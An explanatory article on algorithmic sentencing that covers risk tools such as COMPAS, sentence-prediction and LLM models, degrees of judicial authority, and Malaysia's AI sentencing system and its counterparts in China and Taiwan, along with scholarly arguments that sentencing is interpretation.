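# Algorithmic sentencing: should software recommend sentences or decide them?

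## What do sentencing algorithms do, and when is their output only a recommendation?

Algorithmic sentencing is the use of software or a fixed formula to help choose a convicted person's punishment. A sentencing algorithm turns facts about the offence and the offender into a risk score or a proposed sentence. Risk scores spread through courts in Britain and several other countries from the 1990s, and a few courts, including some in Malaysia, have since tried software that proposes a prison term. A judge normally still pronounces the sentence, and officials describe the output as advice. People disagree about whether it should remain advice, and about whether it is only advice now, since a judge who is free to ignore it may never do so.

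### What the judge has to settle

A criminal statute usually sets a maximum penalty, and sometimes a minimum, and the judge chooses a sentence within those limits. The choice depends partly on aggravating facts, such as a breach of trust or a criminal record, which make the offence worse or the offender more blameworthy, and on mitigating facts, such as a guilty plea, remorse or repayment, which do the reverse. *Purposes of Sentencing* (Hancock, 2017), a paper by an Australian public defender for practising solicitors, lists nearly twenty matters that a sentencing court may consider, including the harm to the victim, the timing of the plea, and the offender's health, age and cultural background.

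How much each fact should count depends on what punishment is for. *Supreme Court* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, lists four aims. Retribution punishes offenders because they deserve it. Deterrence discourages the offender or other people from committing similar crimes. Incapacitation prevents further crimes against the public by removing the offender from society for the length of the sentence. Rehabilitation reforms the offender. Retribution is a response to the past offence, while the other three aims are meant to bring some future benefit.

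One sentence can serve several aims, but the same fact can also support a shorter sentence under one aim and a longer one under another. In an example the Congressional Research Service takes from a US federal appeals court, an offender with diminished mental capacity is less to blame, which supports a lighter sentence, but may also be less able to obey the law, which supports longer custody. The High Court of Australia, in a 1988 judgment that Hancock quotes, called the aims "guideposts to the appropriate sentence but sometimes they point in different directions". The New South Wales statute lists seven purposes without ranking them. The High Court did set one limit that matters for any use of risk scores: a judge may consider public protection in fixing a sentence, but may not extend the sentence beyond what fits the crime merely to keep a dangerous person locked up.

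In an invented case, a carer steals 8,000 from an employer, has one earlier conviction, pleads guilty and has repaid half the money. Retribution and the deterrence of other carers both support a prison term, because the theft broke an employer's trust. Rehabilitation supports a sentence in the community, where the carer could work and repay the other 4,000. Incapacitation depends on how likely the carer is to steal again, and a single earlier conviction is weak evidence of that. The judge has to weigh these considerations against one another, and there is no agreed rule for how much each should count.

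The US Sentencing Commission met the same difficulty when it drafted the first federal guidelines. It fell back on past sentences, reasoning that the judges must already have taken the aims of sentencing into account. An algorithm trained on past sentences relies on the same assumption, usually without anyone having argued for it.

### Four kinds of tool

A risk assessment tool estimates the chance that a person will reoffend and does not itself name a sentence. The best-known example is COMPAS, which the American company Northpointe (now Equivant) first developed in 1998. Its inputs come from the defendant's criminal file and an interview, according to a Wisconsin judgment that Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, quotes at length. The company's own manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), gives the form of the calculation for violent reoffending:

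risk score = − w₁ × (current age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (problems with work and education) + w₅ × (history of non-compliance)

Each weight w reflects how strongly that item correlated with new offences against the person in Northpointe's study data. The company treats the weights as a trade secret.

The sum, or raw score, means little on its own. On the separate general scale, which covers reoffending of any kind, raw scores in the company's reference sample ran from about −2.8 to 1.9. The software therefore compares each raw score with those of a norm group, a large sample of other offenders. The company has ranked this group by score, from lowest to highest, and divided it into ten roughly equal parts. A raw score of 0.1 on the general scale falls in the seventh part of the standard norm group, so the report shows a 7. Reported scores from 1 to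 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

A COMPAS score ranks a person against a comparison group, called a norm group, so a 7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of reoffending. When New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, compared scores on the general scale with rearrests among people on probation, it found that police had rearrested 9.1 per cent of those who scored 1 and 64.1 per cent of those who scored 10. The figure for the whole high-risk group was 53.8 per cent, so nearly half of that group had no new arrest. The same answers can also produce a different score if the norm group changes. Northpointe offers eight norm groups, four for men and four for women, and the agency that buys the software chooses among them. Wisconsin's corrections department drafted a *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* to work out which one suited its own population.

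The manual also describes a hypothetical man with five earlier arrests, including arrests for assault, domestic violence and a weapons offence. He is 51, was first arrested at 33, and has a violence score of 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8. Youth raises the score a great deal, although courts commonly treat it as a reason to punish less. The violence scale also leaves out the current offence, because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict violent reoffending in general. That may well be sound for prediction, but it means the score does not reflect the seriousness of the crime, which is the starting point for retribution. In the carer's case, age and past arrests would affect the score, but the size of the theft and the repayment would not.

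Most risk tools in use are fairly simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, concludes that most use older statistical methods and few use machine learning, in which a program finds the form of the formula from data. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a linear regression, which is a weighted sum. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use in decisions about release before trial, scores nine factors with weights that its designers appear to have rounded to whole numbers. The only working example of advanced machine learning that the review found belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. Ugwudike's *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* reports that several tools now use more advanced techniques. The two papers differ partly because Ugwudike counts logistic regression, a standard statistical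 formula for yes-or-no outcomes, as machine learning.

Other models use past cases to predict the term a court would probably impose, given a written account of the facts. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on 82,138 Chinese criminal cases, with an extra test on 1,698 more. The system searches statutes, local guidelines, law books and more than ten million earlier judgments, lists the facts that bear on the sentence, and then predicts the term. Sentences were divided into ten bands, and a prediction counted as correct if it fell in the same band as the real sentence. The system was correct in 46 per cent of cases in the main test and 44 per cent in the extra one. A much simpler program that looks only at which words occur in the text was correct in 42 and 33 per cent.

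These figures cover the easier part of a court's work, because the researchers excluded cases with several charges, death sentences, life sentences and cases that ended without imprisonment. A model trained on no cases in which the offender stayed out of prison would be likely to predict a prison term in the carer's case, whatever the merits of a community sentence. Accuracy here also means agreement with the judge who heard the case, so if that judge was too harsh, a correct prediction is too harsh as well.

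A guideline calculator applies written rules. The user enters the category of offence, the amount and the relevant circumstances, and the program looks up a starting point and makes fixed adjustments. Chen and colleagues describe a Chinese fraud case that shows what such rules look like. National law provides for three to ten years where the sum is "huge", and Hunan province's guidelines put 50,000 yuan in that class. The defendant had taken exactly that amount, but he had confessed, compensated the victim and obtained forgiveness, and the court gave him the three-year minimum. For the carer, an invented set of rules might start at 20 months for a theft of this size, add 4 for the earlier conviction and subtract 3 for the repayment, then take a third off the resulting 21 for the guilty plea, leaving 14 months. A defence lawyer can check every step of this calculation, which nobody outside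 Northpointe can do with COMPAS.

Finally, someone can describe the case to a large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, and ask for a sentence. The model accepts any fact the user can put into words and returns a term, with reasons if the user wants them. Chen and colleagues gave several of these models their test cases but no access to legal sources. When the models answered immediately, they chose the right band in 11 to 38 per cent of cases, and the largest did much better than the smallest. All were openly available models from the Qwen and Llama families, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

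The written reasons need caution too. Chen and colleagues rewarded their system separately for identifying the relevant facts, because a model can reach the right sentence by faulty reasoning. Irrelevant details may also affect the sentence's length. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested language models on Chinese criminal cases. In one set of results for the model GLM-4, nine of 25 case details that might bias a sentence had a statistically significant link with its length. Chance alone would produce two or three such links at the threshold used.

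### Five degrees of authority

The power of a sentencing tool's output depends on who can change the sentence and who has to explain it, rather than on the kind of tool. A risk score contains no sentence, but a legislature can attach one to it, as Virginia did when it introduced a tool that recommends keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. A calculator that produces an exact term may be only a reference for the judge.

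| Degree of authority | Who can change the sentence | Who must give reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The judge, who starts without a proposal | The judge, for the sentence |
| Non-binding recommendation | The judge, freely | The judge, for the sentence but not for differing from the tool |
| Presumptive recommendation | The judge, on stated grounds | The judge, above all for a departure |
| Recommendation always followed in practice | The judge on paper, but no judge does | The judge, for a figure that came from the tool |
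| Automated sentencing | Nobody at first instance; perhaps a court of appeal | No judge; the designers can explain only the formula |

Suppose that the tool in the carer's case returns 14 months, with a range of 10 to 18.

Some software only gives the judge information. A sentencing information system, which is a database of past sentences, might show that sentences for similar thefts ranged from 10 to 18 months, without suggesting a sentence for the current case. The judge could impose 12 months, 9 months or a community sentence, and would explain the choice as in any other case. COMPAS scores in Wisconsin formally belong in this category, because the state's supreme court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may not treat them as the determinative factor.

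With a non-binding recommendation, the judge sees the software's suggested sentence of 14 months. Suppose the judge gives great weight to the repayment and imposes 9 months. The carer and the prosecutor are entitled to hear why 9 months is right, but the judge doesn't have to explain to anyone why the sentence is five months shorter than the recommendation.

Under a presumptive recommendation, the judge must explain any departure. To impose 9 months, the judge must say why 14 is wrong in this case, perhaps because the tool had no place to record the carer's plan to repay the rest. A judge who imposes 14 can simply note that nothing displaced the recommendation. Because departing takes more work, a judge with a long list of cases has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the carer. The US federal guidelines had roughly this force until 2005. Corrections staff are in a similar position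 under Northpointe's manual, where they are expected to disagree with the score in about one case in ten and to record a reason that supervisors can monitor. A rule could also attach the presumption to the range, so the judge would need special reasons only for a sentence below 10 months or above 18.

If judges always follow a recommendation, it effectively becomes the sentence without any change in the law. Under the statute, the 14 months is still advice, and the judge still signs the reasons. But the carer gets 14 months, the next thief gets the 20 that the tool returns, and after some years nobody can remember a judge departing from the tool's recommendation. Heavy caseloads or fear of criticism could cause this, and so could automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Anchoring is the influence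 of a number already seen on a later numerical judgment, and it can affect judges even when they depart from the recommendation. For example, a judge who would have chosen 8 months without the tool might pass a sentence of 11 after seeing 14, which is three months closer to the recommendation.

For this reason, counting how often judges agree with a recommendation cannot show who is deciding. In England and Wales, probation officers write pre-sentence reports that contain risk scores and propose a sentence. Ugwudike cites official figures for 2022: where a report proposed immediate custody, the court imposed it in 89 per cent of cases. These proposals came from people, not software, and the agreement could have several explanations. Judges may defer to the officers, officers may have learned what their local judges will accept, or both may have read the same file and seen that prison was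 unavoidable. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change the recommendation while keeping the case the same. If the judge in the carer's case would have imposed 20 months if the tool had recommended it, then the tool is setting the sentence, even if the statute calls its output a recommendation.

Automated sentencing removes the judge's step, so the carer's sentence is 14 months because the tool returned 14. A court might still require a clerk to press a key before the order takes effect, but unless the clerk has the power to refuse and actually looks at the case, no person has formed a view about the carer's punishment. The tool's designers can explain why anyone with those entries would get 14 months, but they have never considered this carer. A right of appeal would bring a judge back in, but only for offenders who know they can appeal and choose to, and the judge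 would start from a sentence already in force.

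## Where have courts used algorithmic sentence recommendations?

American states such as Virginia and Pennsylvania have introduced risk scores into sentencing, but these scores don't specify how long a sentence should be. Since February 2020, magistrates in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have used software that proposes a prison term for an individual defendant. Courts in China and Taiwan also have tools that calculate or display sentences, though these tools show judges different kinds of information.

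### How the Malaysian system works

Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak state government, developed the software with the Malaysian judiciary and built it into the courts' electronic case system, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's survey of AI in the country's criminal justice, *Malaysia* (2026). The software first covered two offences, which The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) identifies as drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code. The company trained it on cases decided by courts in Sabah and Sarawak between 2014 and 2019.

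The judges who promoted the system wanted consistency and speed. David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, said that people everywhere complain when one offender gets a year in prison and another gets a fine. His successor, Abang Iskandar, told Liew in an interview for *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* that lawyers may hand the court any number of earlier decisions, which take at least an hour to read, while the program needs a few minutes. He added that the courts picked these offences because they had so much data on them.

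Abang Iskandar listed the program's inputs as employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals, all of which describe the offender rather than the offence. His list can't be complete, since the magistrate at the first hearing also entered the weight of the drug. She entered convictions too, so "acquittals" may be a slip for "convictions". If the program does count acquittals, it is using charges that the prosecution failed to prove. The weight of a drug gives some indication of how serious a possession case is, but no single figure does the same for a rape.

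The company said it had removed race from the formula. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, replied in a 2020 report that such measures were valuable but did not make the system perfect, and that five years of cases was a rather small dataset. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports both statements.

### The first hearings in Kota Kinabalu

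A magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used the system on 19 February 2020. The Chief Justice of Malaysia and Wong attended. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, described the first case step by step.

Christopher Divingson Moinol, who was 26 and unemployed, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine of 100,000 ringgit, or both. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good behaviour bond, which would have kept him out of prison. The prosecution wanted custody as a deterrent because the offence was rampant in Sabah. The magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, opened the program on a large screen and typed in the weight of the drug, any previous convictions, and Moinol's occupation, marital status and age. The program recommended nine months in prison, with what she called "a higher estimated probability of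 52.56%".

She asked Moinol whether he still wanted to plead guilty, and he did. She invited both sides to respond to the recommendation, and both stood by what they had already said. She then sentenced him to nine months.

Wong saw the second chance to plead as an improvement because the defendant could decide knowing the likely sentence. But the second plea also limits the judge's freedom. The forecast is useful to defendants only if the court usually keeps to it, and a defendant who maintains a guilty plea after seeing one figure can fairly complain if the court then imposes a higher one.

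In its next case, the court imposed a longer sentence than the program recommended. Denis P. Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) reports that Ismail, who also represented Modili, asked for less than five months, to run concurrently with an eight-month sentence he was already serving for taking drugs. The program recommended ten months. Kakayun imposed twelve, also concurrent, saying she wanted to send a message to offenders and would-be offenders.

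The program proposed a month less for Moinol than for Modili, although Moinol had sixteen times as much of the drug. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people attribute to AI, lists the system for an unusually high recommendation. The quantity of the drug was only one of the inputs, however, and past courts may have treated both quantities as equally trivial. The men also differed in age, and Modili had another drug conviction. It is unclear whether the program treated it as a previous one, because his eight months ran from 16 December 2019, the date of the possession offence, so both charges may have come from a single arrest. News reports do not give Moinol's record. Without the full inputs and the weights in the formula, nobody can tell whether ten months was a mistake or a fair reflection of past sentences.

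Ismail argued that using the program on Modili breached Article 5(1) of the Federal Constitution, which allows the state to take away a person's liberty only in accordance with law, and Article 8(1), which guarantees equality before the law. He later told Chandran that the Criminal Procedure Code makes no provision for AI in court. He also said that a court should consider only the material before it, and he feared that the program would affect the magistrate's thinking even though she was free to ignore it.

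*Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (New Straits Times, 2020) reports Kakayun's answer to the objection. She said the program would help her decide, using data based on the arguments of the defence and the prosecution, and would analyse cases from 2014 to 2019. This answers only part of the objection. The details she typed in came from the parties, but the earlier cases did not, and a lawyer who has not seen those cases cannot argue that they were too harsh or unlike his client's. She also did not address the worry that the program's proposal would influence her. Her twelve-month sentence shows that she was able to depart from the proposal, but not what she would have imposed if she had never seen it.

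Wong had said that nobody would know whether the system was constitutional until someone tested it in court. Ismail appealed, and the High Court reduced Modili's sentence but gave no explanation, as the Blavatnik School of Government notes. That left open whether the system was constitutional and whether the recommendation had played any part in the reduction. Chandran later wrote that the judge followed the recommendation in the case Ismail appealed, which does not match the reports from the courtroom.

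### What does a "recommended percentage" measure?

Kakayun's written judgment in Modili's case disclosed a little about the program, including a "recommended percentage". Bernama's *AI Must Remain As An Assistive Tool, Not Decision Maker* (2025) reports a speech in which a former Federal Court judge put this at 54 per cent for the ten months. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, a commentary on the judgment, Khong and Ho (2022) try to work out what kind of model could have produced the percentage. They introduce linear regression and logistic regression, both standard statistical methods.

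A linear regression would produce a term directly:

months = b₀ + b₁ × (weight of drug) + b₂ × (previous convictions) + b₃ × (age) + …

The developers choose the b values that bring the formula's answers as close as possible to the sentences in the database. The formula returns a number of months, with no probability attached. A logistic regression instead gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as imprisonment:

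probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is another weighted sum of the same facts. The probability is 50 per cent when z is 0 and close to Moinol's 52.56 per cent when z is about 0.10.

The two formulas could work together, with the logistic one choosing between prison and other outcomes and the linear one calculating the number of months. In that case, 52.56 per cent was the estimated chance of any prison sentence, and the chance of a fine or a bond was more than 47 per cent, which would have strongly supported Ismail's request for a bond. Alternatively, the program may have compared several possible terms and found nine months the most probable. The percentage would then show uncertainty about the length of the sentence, and perhaps none about whether to impose prison. A lawyer who doesn't know which explanation is right cannot make much use of the invitation to respond.

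On either reading, the percentage estimates what courts in Sabah and Sarawak would have done between 2014 and 2019, not how far Moinol deserved nine months.

### Magistrates' use of the system since 2020

Courts in Sarawak later sentenced 205 offenders with the program's help, according to DayakDaily's undated report *AI aids Sarawak court in sentencing of 205 drugs, criminal cases*. The best available figure on how judges used it comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, which looked at cases in both states and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them. In some of the other cases, judges gave a lower sentence because of mitigating facts, and in some they gave a higher one because they thought the recommendation was too weak a deterrent.

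So judges were not automatically adopting the recommendation in the first year. It may still have anchored the sentences of those who departed from it. The report also dates from 2020, when the system was new. Ismail expected deference to grow among junior magistrates, for whom the program "acts like a senior judge", and he thought many lawyers would never challenge it.

In July 2021 the Federal Court's chief registrar announced that lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live, would adopt the system in phases. Courts in Kuala Lumpur began to use it for 20 types of crime. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines and no chance to consult criminal practitioners. This version of the program returns a range derived from sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, which is an odd basis for sentencing in Kuala Lumpur. The prosecutor in Moinol's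 case asked for prison because possession was rampant in Sabah. If earlier courts there had been severe for the same reason, the software would recommend similarly severe sentences in places where possession may not be rampant.

Two later cases show how little the law requires of a judge who follows or rejects the program's recommendation. In 2021 a Kuala Lumpur magistrate sentenced Adrian Kheung Peng Yin for voluntarily causing hurt. The program recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit, and the magistrate imposed 1,800. In 2025 Sukerdi bin Damit appealed against a ten-month sentence for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, arguing that the program's recommendation, which the magistrate had adopted, was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. It reviewed the magistrate's reasoning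 but not the program's. Across Sukerdi's case and the first two drug cases, the program recommended ten months for 0.01 grams, ten for 0.07 and nine for 0.16. Three cases with partly unknown records prove nothing about the formula, but they are a good reason to ask how much weight it gives to quantity.

Accounts conflict on whether courts in peninsular Malaysia now use the system. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), which announces a study of Malaysian practitioners' views of the system, describes a gradual introduction across the peninsula. But Malay Mail's *CJ* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, said the judiciary was still exploring its use there. The peninsular trial was due to end in April 2022 and may never have become permanent. The system's use in Sabah and Sarawak is not in doubt. The Chief Justice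 said that magistrates and Sessions Court judges there were using it and were "not bound" by it.

To explain why human judges are needed, he gave the example of a thief facing an eleventh charge, whose record he said only a judge could treat as aggravating. This is a poor example, because the program takes a defendant's record as an input. His other example, a parent who steals to feed a hungry baby, is much better, because none of the reported inputs could capture that fact. Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026) covers a 2026 speech in which he repeated that technology must not replace judgment where a court has discretion.

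### China

Chinese sentencing rules suit software well because they already work by arithmetic. Under 2021 guidance on common crimes from the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecution service, the judge picks a starting point, increases it for the scale of the offence, and then adjusts the result by a percentage for each further circumstance. The judge may change the final figure by up to 20 per cent to fit the case as a whole, so a calculation of 30 months allows a sentence of 24 to 36 months. If the sentence still seems wrong, the case goes to the court's adjudication committee, a body of its senior judges. A calculator that performs these steps gives a figure that constrains the judge more than the one in Kota Kinabalu, even if the software has no legal status, because the rules limit how far the judge can depart from the figure without the committee.

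Chinese judges also use search tools that return earlier judgments in similar cases. The Supreme People's Court's 2020 guidance requires a search in certain cases, such as when the rules are unclear. Judges should normally follow a "guiding case", a decision the Supreme People's Court has selected as a model. When a party relies on a guiding case, the court must say in its reasons whether it followed it. Most other past judgments are only for reference.

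Some courts have tried software that checks a sentence after the judge has chosen it. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman, Roberts and Wang, 2021) describes programs that compare a judgment with earlier ones and warn if it looks abnormal. Such a warning comes too late to anchor the judge's first thoughts, but it can still discourage departures from past sentences, particularly if a supervisor also sees it.

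Accounts conflict on whether Chinese judges must explain a disagreement with the software. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult an AI system in every case and give written reasons for rejecting its recommendation, which would make the recommendation presumptive. But that December the Supreme People's Court issued a general AI policy that bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, treats its results as only for reference, and allows users to refuse its help or stop using it at any time. The newspaper may have overstated the duty, or local practice may have been stricter than the policy. Even with a right to ignore the software, judges are less free to do so if their superiors monitor unusual sentences.

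Evidence of how software recommendations affect sentences is weak. Chinese courts introduced sentencing guidelines, case searches and new software over the same years, so if disparities between sentences fell, that would not show which change caused the fall.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, began with a sentencing information system in the early 2010s. A user selects the offence and the relevant circumstances, and the system shows how past sentences were distributed, including the highest, lowest and average. The judge then has to decide where the present case belongs.

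The Judicial Yuan later added a tool that does suggest a sentence. Its developers analysed past judgments statistically, then showed the results to panels of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and academics, who could recommend changes. The panels could therefore question past sentencing patterns before the software repeated them. Published accounts of the Malaysian system mention no such step. In 2023 the Judicial Yuan also introduced a version that uses AI to extract the circumstances of each case from judgments.

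The information and suggestions are for reference only. A judge must give reasons for the sentence, as in any case, but does not have to explain separately why it differs from the system's output. As in China, it is hard to find a measurement that isolates the software's effect on sentences.

### Does any court sentence without a judge?

There is no good evidence that any court sends people to prison on an algorithm's output without a judge deciding. The usual counterexample, Estonia, is false. In March 2019, Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for small claims of less than 7,000 euros. Even as reported, the software would have handled civil disputes about money, and a human judge would have heard appeals. The ministry denied the story in February 2022, saying it had no such project and was looking at ways to automate procedural steps. Chandran's article,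 published two months later, still mentions robot judges in Estonia, along with AI judges in China. The Beijing Internet Court's animated "AI judge" answers questions about procedure.

India's Supreme Court proposed draft rules in 2026 that would bar AI from passing sentences (Business Standard, *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts*, 2026), but the proposal doesn't show that courts were already using AI to do so.

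England and Wales have come closest to letting software decide sentences, though the software applies a fixed penalty rather than making a prediction. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows automatic online conviction for specified minor offences that do not carry imprisonment. An adult who pleads guilty online and agrees to the procedure receives a conviction and a standard fine without a magistrate considering the case. The offences the government first proposed included travelling without a train ticket and fishing without a licence. This procedure fits the definition of automated sentencing, but the defendant chooses it, knows the penalty beforehand, and can ask a court to set the conviction aside if it is unjust. The fine is also the same for everyone who commits the offence, so the software does not have to choose a sentence.

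## Is sentencing an act of interpretation?

Unlike the fixed fines in England's online procedure, most sentences depend on the circumstances. Many opponents of automated sentencing argue that someone has to interpret those circumstances before a judge or a program can weigh them. On this view, the judge's main work is deciding how to understand what happened, and any arithmetic comes later and matters less.

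### How a judge gets from facts to a sentence

A judge has to interpret the facts of a case. Suppose the police file shows that the carer made eleven withdrawals with a bank card that the employer had handed over for shopping. "Breach of trust" is a conclusion the judge has to draw from those withdrawals, not another fact in the file. If the employer also owed the carer three months' wages, the judge has to decide whether the carer exploited a dependent person, tried to collect a debt by criminal means, or did some of both.

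The aim a judge chooses for punishment also affects which facts are relevant. If the aim is to deter other carers, the bank card is important and the debt hardly matters. If the aim is rehabilitation, the debt is important, because it suggests that the carer may not steal again once the wages are paid. So a judge cannot collect the relevant facts first and choose an aim afterwards.

Finally, the judge gives reasons, which later courts can use. If the judge accepts that unpaid wages reduce the blame for a theft, a lawyer with an unpaid client can cite the decision in a later case, and the judge in that case can extend, limit or reject it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of law on this process. Pruss explains in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* that, for Dworkin, judges partly find the law and partly make it, reading it in its best light while staying consistent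 with earlier decisions. A program trained on past sentences uses the numbers without the reasons. If the Malaysian developers added Modili's case to their database, it would record the sentence of twelve months for 0.01 grams, but not that the magistrate had wanted to send a message.

In everyday sentencing, reasons probably matter less than this suggests. Most magistrates' decisions bind no other court, and the High Court gave no explanation when it reduced Modili's sentence. Judges' stated reasons may also be incomplete. Pruss describes an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave American federal judges a fictitious case, varying how strongly earlier case law supported the defendant and how sympathetic he seemed. The defendant's personal characteristics predicted the decisions better than the case law did, yet the judges' written reasons mentioned only legal principles. The judges were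 not choosing a sentence, where personal circumstances are often relevant, but the result suggests that written reasons may not fully record how a judge read a case.

### Discretion and the aims of punishment

This kind of interpretation requires some freedom, and du Bois-Pedain (2017) describes how much in *In Defence of Substantial Sentencing Discretion*. She calls discretion "substantial" when a judge exercises it with direct reference to the values and goals of punishment, and this engagement justifies the sentence. A judge with substantial discretion would ask what prison would achieve in the carer's case and what it would do to the carer, while a judge without it would ask which category the theft belongs in and look up the result.

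She was writing about sentencing guidelines, but the constraints she describes could also specify a guideline calculator. They standardise the factors that make a case more or less serious and tie each level of seriousness to a narrow band of punishments. They also stop judges who emphasise different aims from reaching different outcomes.

Du Bois-Pedain argues that a sentence also looks forward, because it sets the terms on which society will go on dealing with the offender. For the carer, those terms might include repaying the other 4,000 and staying out of other people's homes for a time, which cannot be worked out from a measure of how serious the theft was. Du Bois-Pedain also considers the familiar claim that every case is unique, along with appeals to judicial independence and mercy, but concludes that these do not show that judges need substantial discretion in every case.

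She also draws on interviews with judges, courtroom observation and case files, which suggest that people who approach sentencing this way tend to look for moderate sentences. That finding will appeal to readers who think courts punish too harshly, but it does not show that the moderate sentences were right.

If sentencing is interpretation, judges should disagree most about cases that support more than one reading. The research that du Bois-Pedain reviews mostly fits this. Judges given the same written cases tend to agree about the gravest crimes and to differ most on the borderline between prison and a community sentence. She shows how a small disagreement at a borderline can produce a large difference in sentences. German courts must decide whether to sentence an offender aged 18 to 20 as a youth or as an adult. Two judges with almost the same view of an offender's maturity may decide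 this differently, and their sentences will then differ greatly because the two regimes do.

Du Bois-Pedain's most striking example is less convincing. Palys and Divorski asked Canadian judges to sentence an 18-year-old Indigenous man with a minor record. He and an older accomplice had held an elderly couple at gunpoint in their home, beaten them severely and tied them up. The proposed sentences ranged from a suspended sentence to 13 years, with a median of six. Du Bois-Pedain suggests that the judges were trying to follow a section of the Criminal Code that tells courts to consider alternatives to prison, particularly for Aboriginal offenders. But Parliament added that section in the mid-1990s, about a decade after Palys and Divorski published their results. The offender's youth and the judges' personal attitudes may each explain part of the range. Even a disagreement that comes from interpretation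 can be unfair to the offender who gets the harsher judge.

### Stories and lists of factors

Cyrus Tata, a sentencing scholar at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, argues that judges read a case as a whole story of a familiar type rather than building a sentence from separate factors. Each fact gets its importance from the story. In one story, a carer who has gone unpaid for months steals in a panic about the rent, and an earlier conviction is an old lapse. In another, a thief looks for work with people who cannot check their own bank statements, and the same conviction is part of a pattern. A list of factors would record one earlier conviction in both. For Tata, the list in a judge's reasons is largely a way of presenting the decision, and a poor guide to how the judge reached it.

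Du Bois-Pedain notes that lawyers, probation officers and judges rarely have trouble saying roughly what sentence a case will attract. One would expect this if they recognise types of case, though they might instead be quickly weighing a few important factors.

Osler's *Rule Complexity, Story Complexity, Mercy & Hope* makes a similar contrast in American criminal law. Rule complexity lies in codes, guidelines and procedures, and story complexity lies in the human events they deal with. His main example of rule complexity is the federal guideline on theft and fraud. It sets a base level, raises it according to the amount lost, and then adjusts it for about two dozen other matters, including stealing from a veterans' memorial, possessing five or more fake identity documents and dealing in stolen vehicle parts.

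Osler argues that two dozen facts do not make a fairly full story, because a story also needs a chronological thread. In the carer's case, the debt may help to explain the theft if the wages stopped before the first withdrawal, but not if the employer stopped paying after noticing that money was missing. A form with one box for unpaid wages and another for theft would look the same in both cases.

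Osler's central case is Jason Hernandez, whom a federal court sentenced to life without parole at 21 for a non-violent drug offence. Under conspiracy law, Hernandez was responsible for 32.5 kilograms of crack cocaine because he knew that other members of the group were moving powder cocaine and cooking it into crack. He later described his life and hopes in a petition to President Obama, who commuted the sentence in 2013. Osler credits the story Hernandez told in the petition with freeing him from a sentence the rules had produced.

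The Hernandez case shows that a story can expose an excessive sentence. It is less clear that judges would sentence better if they heard more stories, because an equally deserving prisoner may tell a story badly or have nobody to help. Osler wants to keep rules but make more room for stories. Software might address one of his complaints, that full-time federal prosecutors understand the guidelines better than defence lawyers who use them occasionally. A free calculator would narrow that gap, but it would also make it easier for officials to add more adjustments.

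In *The Rule of Law After Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Katie Szilagyi applies the idea of storytelling to law as a whole. She argues that people make sense of their shared world by creating and contesting law, and that hard cases allow courts to revise the resulting narratives. The book has a chapter on sentencing software. Her earlier article on the same subject, *Algorithmic Sentencing & Displaced Judicial Discretion* (2025), presents storytelling as a solution to the problems AI creates for the rule of law.

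She mainly objects that machine learning and large language models reduce interpretation to administration. An administrator sorts cases into existing categories, while an interpreter can also ask whether the categories are good. If past courts ignored unpaid wages when they sentenced carers, a program trained on their sentences would probably leave them out too. The carer's lawyer could point out the injustice, but under automated sentencing nobody at the hearing would have the power to act on it.

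Human courts also do a good deal of administration. A magistrate with forty cases to hear in a morning sorts most of them into familiar types. Officials can also revise a program's categories, as the panels in Taiwan could when they reviewed past sentencing patterns. But such a revision usually comes too late for the person whose case revealed the problem, while a judge can depart from the usual category when deciding that case.

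### How a risk score changes the question

Software can also change what the judge is trying to decide. Pruss calls this domain distortion, meaning that a method brings its own assumptions into a field and affects how people reason there.

Pruss argues that risk tools introduce legal formalism, the view that legal rules have fixed meanings that judges can discover and apply, so each case has one correct outcome. The legal realists of the early twentieth century objected that rules are often uncertain, that lawyers can read the same precedent differently, and that judges respond to matters outside the legal text. In her view, people who use a risk tool to remove discretion are siding with the formalists, because the tool returns the same output for the same inputs and cannot reinterpret a rule as the world changes.

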